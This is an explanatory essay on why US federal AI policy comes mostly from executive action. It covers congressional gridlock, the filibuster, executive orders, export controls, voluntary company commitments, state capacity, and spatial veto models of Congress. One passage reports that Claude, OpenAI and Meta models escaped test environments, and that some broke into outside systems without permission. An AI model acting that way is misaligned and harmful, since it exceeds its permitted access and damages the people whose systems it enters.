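# Why the United States Governs AI by Executive Action: Congressional Gridlock and State Capacity

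## How federal rules are made, and what state capacity means

Most federal rules on advanced artificial intelligence in the United States have come from presidents and the agencies under them. Some were written orders, others were conditions on trade or purchasing, and many were promises that companies made to officials and could drop without penalty. Congress has contributed comparatively little. One common explanation is that Congress struggles to pass laws on contested issues. Another is that the government may lack the people, tools and procedures to carry out a decision once it is made, which political scientists call a problem of state capacity.

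Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Democrats win House, take control of Congress* (2026), and they take over on January 3, 2027. Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029.

### The path of a bill

A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress have passed and the president has signed, or that Congress has passed over a veto. Any member of the House of Representatives (435 seats) or the Senate (100 seats) can introduce a bill. The bill then goes to the committee that handles its subject, and many get no further. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue in detail, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service. The chair, always a member of the majority party, picks the ones that get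 attention. If the committee takes up a bill, its members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the result to the full chamber. If a majority votes no, the bill stops there.

A bill that clears committee goes on a calendar, but party leaders may never bring it to the floor. House leaders who want a vote have two main options. They can suspend the usual rules, which limits debate to 40 minutes and bars amendments but requires a two-thirds vote to pass the bill. Or they can ask the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine of thirteen seats, to set the terms of debate for the bill. It then needs only a simple majority, so a united House majority can pass it quickly.

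The Senate is different because of the filibuster, which is any tactic that blocks a measure by keeping it from a vote. Senators may debate most questions without limit, and no rule lets a simple majority cut them off. To end debate through a procedure called cloture, sixteen senators sign a motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. If three-fifths of all senators agree, normally 60, debate can run for at most 30 more hours. The bill then needs only a simple majority to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* points out that most bills face two possible filibusters, one on the motion to take the bill up and one on the bill itself. Opponents rarely need to stand and talk for days. A majority leader who expects to fall short of 60 votes may leave the bill off the schedule, and sponsors may give up provisions to avoid a filibuster.

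Both chambers must then agree on identical text. They trade amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise, and the bill can die if neither side gives way. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents its return. To override a veto, two-thirds of those voting in each chamber must support the bill. That rarely happens, so sponsors usually bargain with the White House early.

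A signed law can still lack money. Congress funds agencies through separate appropriations bills, twelve a year according to a Gerontological Society of America guide, so it can create a testing office by statute and then decline to pay for it. Appropriations bills also face the filibuster and the veto. A bill lapses if it has not become law when its two-year Congress ends, so sponsors of any AI bill still pending in December 2026 will have to start again in January.

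These thresholds limit what the November election can change. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, their largest majority since 2009 (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). That is enough to confirm or reject nominees and to pass certain budget measures that are exempt from the filibuster, but it is four votes short of cloture on most other bills. The majority could try to weaken the filibuster. Ending debate on a formal amendment to the Senate's standing rules takes a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority can set a new precedent for how the Senate interprets its rules, which senators call the nuclear option. Senate majorities have used it to lower the threshold for nominations.

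Democrats would need 51 votes of their own to abolish the filibuster for legislation, because Vice President JD Vance would break a tie for the Republicans. At least four members of their caucus publicly oppose outright abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), and a sixth defection would defeat it. Even if they succeeded, Trump could still veto bills. While the filibuster stands, an AI bill backed by every Senate Democrat needs the votes of four Republican senators and Trump's signature. To override a veto, it needs eleven Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

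### What the executive can do without a new law

Executive action means anything the president or agencies do without a new statute. Most of it still depends on statutes Congress has already passed, which give the president or an agency the power to act. This power is called delegated authority.

The best-known instrument is the executive order, a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress. By custom, the White House budget office circulates a draft among the agencies, and Justice Department lawyers review it, though presidents have skipped these steps without legal consequence. Agencies must follow a lawful order, but a private company must do so only where a statute or the Constitution gives the president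 authority over it.

A president can revoke their own or a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and courts can stop officials from enforcing an unlawful one. Congress can cancel an order that rests on power it delegated to the president, but this takes a new statute, which the president may veto. Congress cannot directly revoke an order that rests on a power the Constitution gives exclusively to the president, as the National Constitution Center notes.

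Agency regulations apply directly to private companies if a statute has delegated the subject to the agency. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to the main ones and issues a final rule, which often takes more than a year. The agency must normally repeat this process to repeal the rule, so a new president cannot revoke it just by signing an order. A court can also strike the rule down, and Congress can cancel it by a resolution that the president can veto.

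The government is also a very large customer, and it can set conditions in its contracts with the companies that sell to it. A company can avoid those conditions by giving up the business. The conditions may change each time the presidency changes party. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one case outside AI. An order from the George H. W. Bush administration required contractors to tell employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in January 2009.

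Export controls can be much stronger. They bind anyone who sends a controlled item abroad, and sometimes anyone who shares it with a foreigner in the United States, and officials can apply them to a single company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a company that it needs a license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm called the step unprecedented. Anthropic disabled access to both models, and the government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export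 controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Commerce reversed the decision just as easily, lifting the restrictions on June 30, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The softest form of executive action is the negotiated voluntary commitment, a company's public promise to the government that carries no legal penalty if the company breaks it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, has voluntary agreements with major developers to examine models for national security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). These agreements last only as long as both sides want them. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports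 that in May 2026 the White House invited the heads of leading AI companies to a signing ceremony for an order built on voluntary cooperation, but a few last-minute calls were enough to halt the order. Executive action can therefore be blocked from within the executive branch, but the process is informal and hard to see from outside.

None of these tools gives a president a general power to set aside state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, must rest on an act of Congress. States such as New York and California have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026 would temporarily preempt certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Trump had already tried a different route with an order in December 2025 that told agencies to challenge state AI laws and tied federal money, including broadband funds,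 to how states regulate. Ko and Stroud (2026), in *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, argue that this discouraged state lawmaking without displacing any law. They cite a Utah bill that won unanimous committee support and then failed after federal officials and industry opposed it. The example fits their argument, but because both groups opposed the bill, it is hard to tell how much the order itself contributed.

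### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, and it can vary by task. A government may be very good at mailing pension checks but poor at judging whether a piece of software is dangerous.

An agency ordered to test AI models before their release needs a mandate, so that its staff may do the work and other agencies will cooperate. It also needs money for the testing and people who can design the tests, such as one that measures how well a model can break into computer networks. It needs computers to run the tests, and for some tests those computers must be secure enough for classified work. Finally, it needs access to the models, which are on the developers' servers.

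Each of these can be missing while the others are in place. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), for example, supplied a mandate by giving several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It could not supply new money, and its terms apply "subject to the availability of appropriations". Trump also gave the government's personnel office 60 days to widen a hiring track for cybersecurity specialists, but specialists may not apply. Access depends on the companies, which may choose to give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. The order rules out reading the section on this early access as authority for a compulsory license.

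An agency's capacity depends on whether it has what a particular task requires, so a large agency can still lack it. A small office with the right thirty people may be able to run a hacking test that a department of a hundred thousand cannot, if nobody in the department knows how to write one. More staff and a larger budget increase capacity only if they supply what the agency lacks.

Legal authority is also separate from capacity. CAISI can test models under agreements that companies are not legally required to sign, so it has some capacity despite having little power to compel them. Conversely, Obama had wide latitude to set policy when he ordered the detention facility at Guantánamo Bay closed in 2009, but it stayed open. The Congressional Research Service uses the case to show that an order alone may not achieve its aim. Congress barred the spending that the plan required, so the case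 also shows that not every failure is a sign of weak administration. An order can fail because the agency could not do the job, because opponents elsewhere blocked it, or because officials never much wanted it done. These causes call for different remedies, even though the outcome looks the same.

### Frontier models and the speed of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose that status without changing, because developers release better ones. The June 2026 order uses a narrower legal category, the "covered frontier model," which depends on advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials can adjust that threshold as models improve, whereas changing a threshold fixed in statute would require Congress to pass another law.

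This is one form of the pacing problem, the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law can respond. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that Claude Fable 5 went live on a Tuesday in June 2026 and was offline by that Friday. The controls were lifted on June 30, and the whole episode took three weeks. If a bill is filibustered twice, cloture alone can take a good part of three weeks, after months in committee. A proposed regulation would usually still be open for comment at that point.

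Letters and phone calls are faster than statutes, but they often cover only one company or only those willing to comply, they can skip outside review, and the next official can withdraw them. A developer planning a model for the following year learns little from them about which rules will apply. Statutes and regulations make that clearer, but they may arrive after the models they were written for are no longer at the frontier.

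There are five competing views on why federal AI policy took this shape and who should make it. The first is that decisions fall to the president because of gridlock, in which no change to a policy can win all the approvals it needs to become law. The second is that presidents act alone because they prefer to, and would do so even with a cooperative Congress. The third is that the problem is weak state capacity, so new rules from any source would disappoint until the government can carry them out. The fourth is that decisions this important belong in statutes, so it is crucial whether Congress can still write them. The fifth is that existing regulators, the courts and the states can handle much of AI policy with the powers they already have.

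## What presidents have ordered on AI since 2019

### The first two orders

Trump signed the first executive order devoted to AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 13859), on February 11, 2019. China had announced in 2017 that it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States had no comparable plan. The order told agencies that fund research to treat AI as a priority and to open more government data and computing time to researchers. It provided no new money and placed no duties on companies. It gave the White House budget office 180 days to write guidance on how agencies should regulate products that use AI, with an emphasis on avoiding needless barriers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods, had the same deadline to plan the government's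 role in writing technical standards.

The second order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 13960), followed on December 3, 2020. It dealt with the government's own use of AI, which officials feared the public would not trust. Trump set out nine principles for civilian agencies, including that their AI be accurate, secure and open to monitoring. Each agency had to list its uses of AI every year, starting within about eight months, and fix or retire those that broke the principles. Like the first order, it bound no company. Congress wrote the yearly list into a statute in December 2022, so a later president could not end it by revoking the order.

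### Biden's voluntary commitments and Executive Order 14110

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. In May 2023 the White House called in the heads of leading AI companies, and on July 21 President Joe Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments:

- to have employees and outside experts try to make new models misbehave before release, a practice known as red-teaming, including in biology and cybersecurity;
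- to share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, against theft;
- to make it easy for outsiders to report flaws;
- to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks;
- to publish each model's abilities and limits;
- to study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
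- to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then on the market. The companies set no deadlines and named no outside body to check on them. They said the promises would last until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect, so both sides presented the deal as a temporary step toward binding rules. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

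Biden went much further on October 30, 2023, with *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14110). It gave federal agencies well over a hundred tasks, most with deadlines of a year or less. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. The Office of Management and Budget had 150 days to tell agencies how to manage their own AI, and each agency then had to appoint a chief AI officer. The order also covered visas for AI specialists, discrimination in housing and hiring, and screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA.

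The order mainly required private companies to report to the government. Using the 1950 Defense Production Act, Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples were helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and their red-teaming results. The order did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model, or to stop if a test result was bad.

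That definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so the order used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in until Commerce wrote a better test. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>23</sup>.

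A developer can estimate the total before training starts. A common rule of thumb for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or roughly 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is just over the threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of it, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

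Companies also had to report any computing cluster with very fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. Reaching that speed took between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI processor of the time, depending on the numerical precision. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just under twelve days. Real training runs reach perhaps 40 percent of the theoretical speed, so they would take about a month.

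A company could tell whether it was above this threshold without any government test. But the amount of computing is only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same number of operations, so a later model could be more dangerous than GPT-4 and still fall below the threshold.

Two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. That October, Biden issued a national security memorandum that gave the institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. On January 14, 2025, in his last week in office, Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to find federal land that companies could lease for AI data centers. Companies that took a lease would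 have had to meet security conditions.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Executive Order 14110, arguing that it held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term, in an order that canceled dozens of Biden's directives. This ended the instruction behind the reporting duty less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

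Revoking an order does not by itself undo what agencies have already done under it, so three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Order 14179). It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI. It gave the budget office 60 days to rewrite its guidance on how agencies use and buy AI, and gave three senior White House aides, including David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, 180 days to produce an action plan. The order placed no duties on companies.

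The testing institute survived, though Commerce renamed it CAISI in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. This is some evidence that the two administrations disagreed less about testing for national security risks than about the rest of Biden's program.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House promotional release, summarizes the plan's broad aims as speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and leading abroad. Most of the plan concerns removing rules, building data centers and exporting American technology, but it also recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers. The plan has no legal force of its own, so each recommendation depends on an agency with the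 authority and money to act on it.

Trump signed three orders the same day to start the work. One sped up federal permits for large data centers and revoked Biden's order on leasing federal land. Another gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program through which groups of companies could apply for help exporting complete American AI packages. The third, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Executive Order 14319), gave the budget office 120 days to write guidance, after which agencies had to require in their contracts for language models that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral. A vendor that broke these terms could lose the contract and have to pay the cost of removing its model. The penalties apply only to companies that sell to the government.

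In November 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in a platform for AI research called the Genesis Mission. Representatives of 24 technology companies met officials the next month, and the companies signed memorandums of understanding, according to E&E News' *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Trump also issued the order against state AI laws in December 2025. In March 2026 companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a pledge that new data centers would not raise household electricity prices, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). By the spring of 2026 the administration was regularly getting signed promises from AI companies, but it had not yet asked them for any about dangerous models.

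### Claude Mythos Preview and the canceled signing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Trump had come into office promising to clear away Biden's rules, but now a private company was deciding by itself who could first use a tool with obvious military and criminal value. Another developer might build an equally capable model and simply put it on sale. CAISI's testing agreements gave the White House an obvious place to start. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI examine early versions of their models before public release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

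Officials also drafted an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House called off the ceremony after the last-minute phone calls that Frazier and Rozenshtein report.

The text that Trump signed twelve days later is the best clue to what the callers wanted. It cut the voluntary review period from 90 days to 30, which Politico called a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The leading developers release a new model every few months, so a 90-day wait could take up much of a model's time at the frontier. The review was optional in both versions, so a fight over its length suggests that companies expected it to be hard to refuse in practice.

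### The order of June 2, 2026

The order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), does not mention Mythos or Anthropic, but it closely fits the episode because nearly every provision concerns hacking. It contains little on biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems, both of which Biden's order covered.

Much of the order is about defending the government's computers. The Pentagon, which the order calls the Department of War, and the committee that oversees national security systems had 30 days to make cyber defense a priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, had 30 days to issue directives to other agencies. It also had to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate.

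The Treasury Department had 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts foreign communications. When many organizations scan the same popular software with capable models, they are likely to report the same flaws to the few people who maintain it. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm which flaws are real and decide which repairs to release first. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

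The provisions on frontier models gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified benchmarks, which are standardized tests of hacking ability that determine which models count as "covered frontier models". This reverses the 2023 approach of using a computing threshold, which is easy to apply but measures danger badly. A hacking test measures one danger directly, but it works only if the government can write a good test and get hold of the model. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible.

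The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a company could ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The framework clearly resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government now gets the model before the partners do and helps choose them.

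Public release may come weeks or months after the partners get the model, so the 30 days are not a waiting period before public release. The order does not set a minimum, and it does not let officials hold back a model with alarming test results.

Finally, the attorney general must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This provision acts most directly against private conduct, but it relies on existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud and creates no new offense.

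The order's bar on compulsory licensing, "preclearance" and permits applies only to its section on frontier models. It therefore ruled out only one legal route to a license. Commerce used a different route ten days after the signing, when it sent Anthropic the export-control letter.

In early August officials went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics warned Washington might be quietly deciding who got a head start. The order had classified the benchmarks but had not required the framework to be secret. On September 9 a group of policy advocates told Trump in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework had to be public.

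### "Super Intelligence" and the September accord

Over the summer, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. Calls for binding rules grew, and on September 29, 2026, Trump brought the heads of the largest AI companies to the White House.

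Trump signed two documents that day, but only one was an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026), and it requires nothing of companies. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026). A president cannot reword a statute, so existing laws still say "artificial intelligence", and Trump called on Congress to change them.

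The new name can cause confusion. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability, but the White House uses it for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text with a page of signatures. The signers were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out what the companies agreed to:

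- **Internal controls.** Each company should monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal checking team.** A team inside the company should verify that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
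- **An external auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls.
- **A board committee.** An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee the work, receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that problems get fixed.
- **Regular meetings.** The companies will meet to set standards and best practices for safety.

Compared with the 2023 commitments, the accord contains less about what companies should tell the public and more about how they should organize themselves. Its most substantial addition is the external auditor. In 2023 the companies promised outside red-teaming of their models, but not an independent review of whether their safeguards worked. However, the company hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board, which creates a conflict of interest familiar from corporate accounting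 scandals.

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into laws or regulations. The 2023 commitments also referred to future regulation, but three years later no federal rule had replaced them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal duties. Those involved disagreed about whether it was enough. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. This suggests that the White House was not waiting for a bill, which would weaken any explanation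 that blames only Congress.

### From October to December 2026

The White House followed up on the accord without another executive order. On October 4, Trump announced in a social media post a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as companies. A social media post cannot give a task force legal powers, but its members keep the powers of their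 own offices. A call from Ferguson may still carry weight with companies because the FTC polices unfair business practices.

The accord set no dates. The task force met the six companies at the start of December, and on December 3 the White House published a schedule, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The schedule remains voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

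## The view that a blocked Congress pushes decisions to the president

Congress could have turned the promises in the September accord into legal duties at any time. It may not have done so because its procedures let too many people stop a bill, which leaves decisions to the president, who can act alone. Trump encouraged this reading in December 2025, shortly before signing the order against state AI laws. Everett (2025), in *AI regulation delays plague Congress*, interpreted the coming order as a message that the president would make policy if Congress would not. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told Everett that states wanted to regulate AI because Congress was slow.

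### Veto players and pivots

In *Veto Players*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (2002) defines a veto player as anyone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. The US Constitution creates three: the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis calls the policies that all of them prefer to the existing one its winset. The winset shrinks when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. When it is very small, no large change can pass. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in the United Kingdom, which can therefore change its laws much more easily.

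Tsebelis does not treat this stability as a fault, since it benefits people who like the existing law. But he expects bureaucrats and judges to become more active and independent when the legislature cannot change the law. This explains why power would shift away from Congress, but it does not explain why that power would go to the president, who is also one of the veto players.

Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) made the idea more precise for the United States by identifying the legislators, called pivots, whose votes decide whether a bill survives. Magazinnik's MIT lectures, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, describe the order of moves. The median legislator, who has equal numbers of colleagues on either side, proposes a bill or leaves the law alone. The filibuster pivot then decides whether the bill gets a final vote. The president signs or vetoes it, and two-thirds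 of Congress can override a veto.

The gridlock interval is the range of existing policies that no bill can change under these rules. It can be wide even when one party controls the White House and both chambers, because the majority party seldom has 60 senators. This matters for AI because Republicans held all three throughout 2025 and 2026. The theory also explains why bills that pass tend to have large, bipartisan majorities.

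### A worked example

Suppose that all possible federal policies on frontier models lie on a scale from 0 (no rules at all) to 100 (a ban on new models). Everyone prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position. Someone at position *x*, comparing a bill with an existing policy at *q*, will accept anything between *q* and

2*x* − *q*,

which is the point equally far from *x* on the other side.

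The positions below are illustrative, but their order follows from the number of seats each party holds, assuming every Democrat wants stricter rules than every Republican. There are two 60-vote pivots because a minority can filibuster a bill that tightens the rules or one that loosens them. A veto override needs both chambers, so the override pivot represents whichever chamber is harder to win over.

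| | December 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| President | 20 | 20 |
| Override pivot, for a stricter law | 24 | 28 |
| 60-vote Senate pivot, for a stricter law | 30 | 40 |
| House median | 36 | 60 |
| 60-vote Senate pivot, for a looser law | 64 | 68 |
| Gridlock interval | 24 to 64 | 28 to 68 |

In December 2026, the Senate has 53 Republicans, so a stricter law needs every Democrat and 13 Republicans to reach 60 votes. The pivot is the thirteenth most willing Republican, whose position is 30. A looser law needs every Republican and seven Democrats, so the pivot is the seventh most willing Democrat, whose position is 64.

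If existing law is at 32, the House median would like a slightly stricter law, but the Senate pivot at 30 already finds the law too strict and will not vote to end debate. Trump and many Republican senators would like a looser law, but the House median and the Senate pivot at 64 would not. Neither change can pass, so the law stays at 32.

A much laxer law would be easier to change. If the law stood at 10, the override pivot would accept any bill up to 38, so the House median could get a bill at 36 past a veto. If the law stood at 20, the override pivot would accept nothing above 28, and if it stood at 24, the pivot would accept no tightening at all.

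Gridlock can explain the lack of a frontier AI statute only if existing law is inside the gridlock interval. If the law is as lax as many critics believe, Krehbiel's model predicts that Congress would have tightened it, so something else must have stopped the bill. It may have been party leadership. The model leaves parties out, but House leaders can keep a bill off the floor even if it has the votes to pass.

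### The same scale in January 2027

NBC News estimates that the new House will have 259 Democrats, so the House median jumps to 60 in the example. In the Senate, the pivot for a stricter law is now the fourth most willing Republican, at 40. If policy starts at 32, that senator will accept anything up to 48.

A bill at 48 can therefore pass both chambers. Trump vetoes it because it is much further from his position at 20 than the existing law at 32 is. Overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans, according to *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* (Stevenson, 2026). The legislator at the override pivot, 28, prefers the existing law, so the bill dies. The election has moved the obstacle from the Senate to the president's veto, and the gridlock interval is still 40 points wide.

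Abolishing the filibuster would not help Democrats tighten the rules. It would remove the Senate pivot at 68 and lower the upper end of the interval to the House median at 60 (assuming the middle senator is no stricter than that). The veto would keep the lower end at 28. Only laws between 60 and 68 would become easier to change, and they would all become looser. This is a more exact version of Independent Voter News' observation that reform may not matter until 2029.

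These positions could shift if Republicans come to see opposing Trump as less risky. Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Stevenson that coalitions large enough to override a veto no longer looked inconceivable.

### What a president can do alone

Terry Moe and William Howell's *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (1999) adds the president's ability to act first. A president who issues an order has already changed the policy. Congress must then pass a new law to change it back, and the president can veto that law. The president can therefore shift policy to any point that Congress lacks the votes to reverse.

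In January 2027, this lets Trump move policy from 32 to 28. The House median and at least 60 senators would object, but 28 is exactly what the override pivot wants. If he moved policy to 20, the override pivot would accept anything up to 36, and Congress could leave him with a stricter policy than the 32 he started with. In December 2026 he could have moved it to 24, so the election reduces how far he can move policy by four points.

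Moe and Howell think a model like this understates presidential power, because Congress is worse at responding than the model assumes. Members of Congress share an interest in protecting its authority, but each is elected by a particular district or state and judges an order mainly by its effects there. A member who likes the policy has little reason to fight over who made it. Even a majority that wants to respond must get a bill through committees and both chambers, and Congress overrides only about 7 percent of vetoes.

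A president can sometimes get Congress to pass a law by credibly threatening to act alone. *Anticipating Unilateralism* (2020) gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who threatened in 1942 to control farm prices himself after Congress had exempted them from wartime price controls. Congress then passed the law he wanted. Trump's order against state AI laws has worked less well. Six months later, Congress had produced only a discussion draft on preemption.

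Legal limits reduce how far the president can move policy. They matter most for a president who wants strict rules, because existing statutes give the government few powers over AI developers. If a president at 75 faced the December 2026 Congress, reversing an order over a veto would take the votes of the 67 senators who most favor loose rules, and the strictest of them is a Democrat at, say, 68. If votes in Congress were the only limit, the president could raise policy from 32 to 68. But if existing statutes allow the government to demand reports and not to require licenses, the president may get only to 40 and would need a new statute for the remaining 28 points.

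Biden's 2023 order fits this pattern, since it required reports from developers but did not require them to get permission. But Biden may not have wanted licensing, so the order does not prove that the law stopped him from imposing it.

Moe and Howell expected courts to be fairly lenient about these limits, since presidents appoint the judges and courts depend on the executive branch to enforce their rulings. The Supreme Court has since become stricter by requiring, under its major questions doctrine, clear authorization from Congress for executive action of vast economic or political significance.

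Presidents also lose their main advantage when an order needs new money, because Congress can then defeat it by doing nothing. Moe and Howell therefore expected presidents to favor actions that cost little. They also expected presidents to be bolder in foreign policy, where fewer organized groups of voters have a direct stake. The AI record looks similar. Most of the orders assigned work to existing staff, and the harshest measure against a developer, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, used powers over exports. But the export statutes also give the president unusually broad authority, so the law may explain that choice just as well as politics does.

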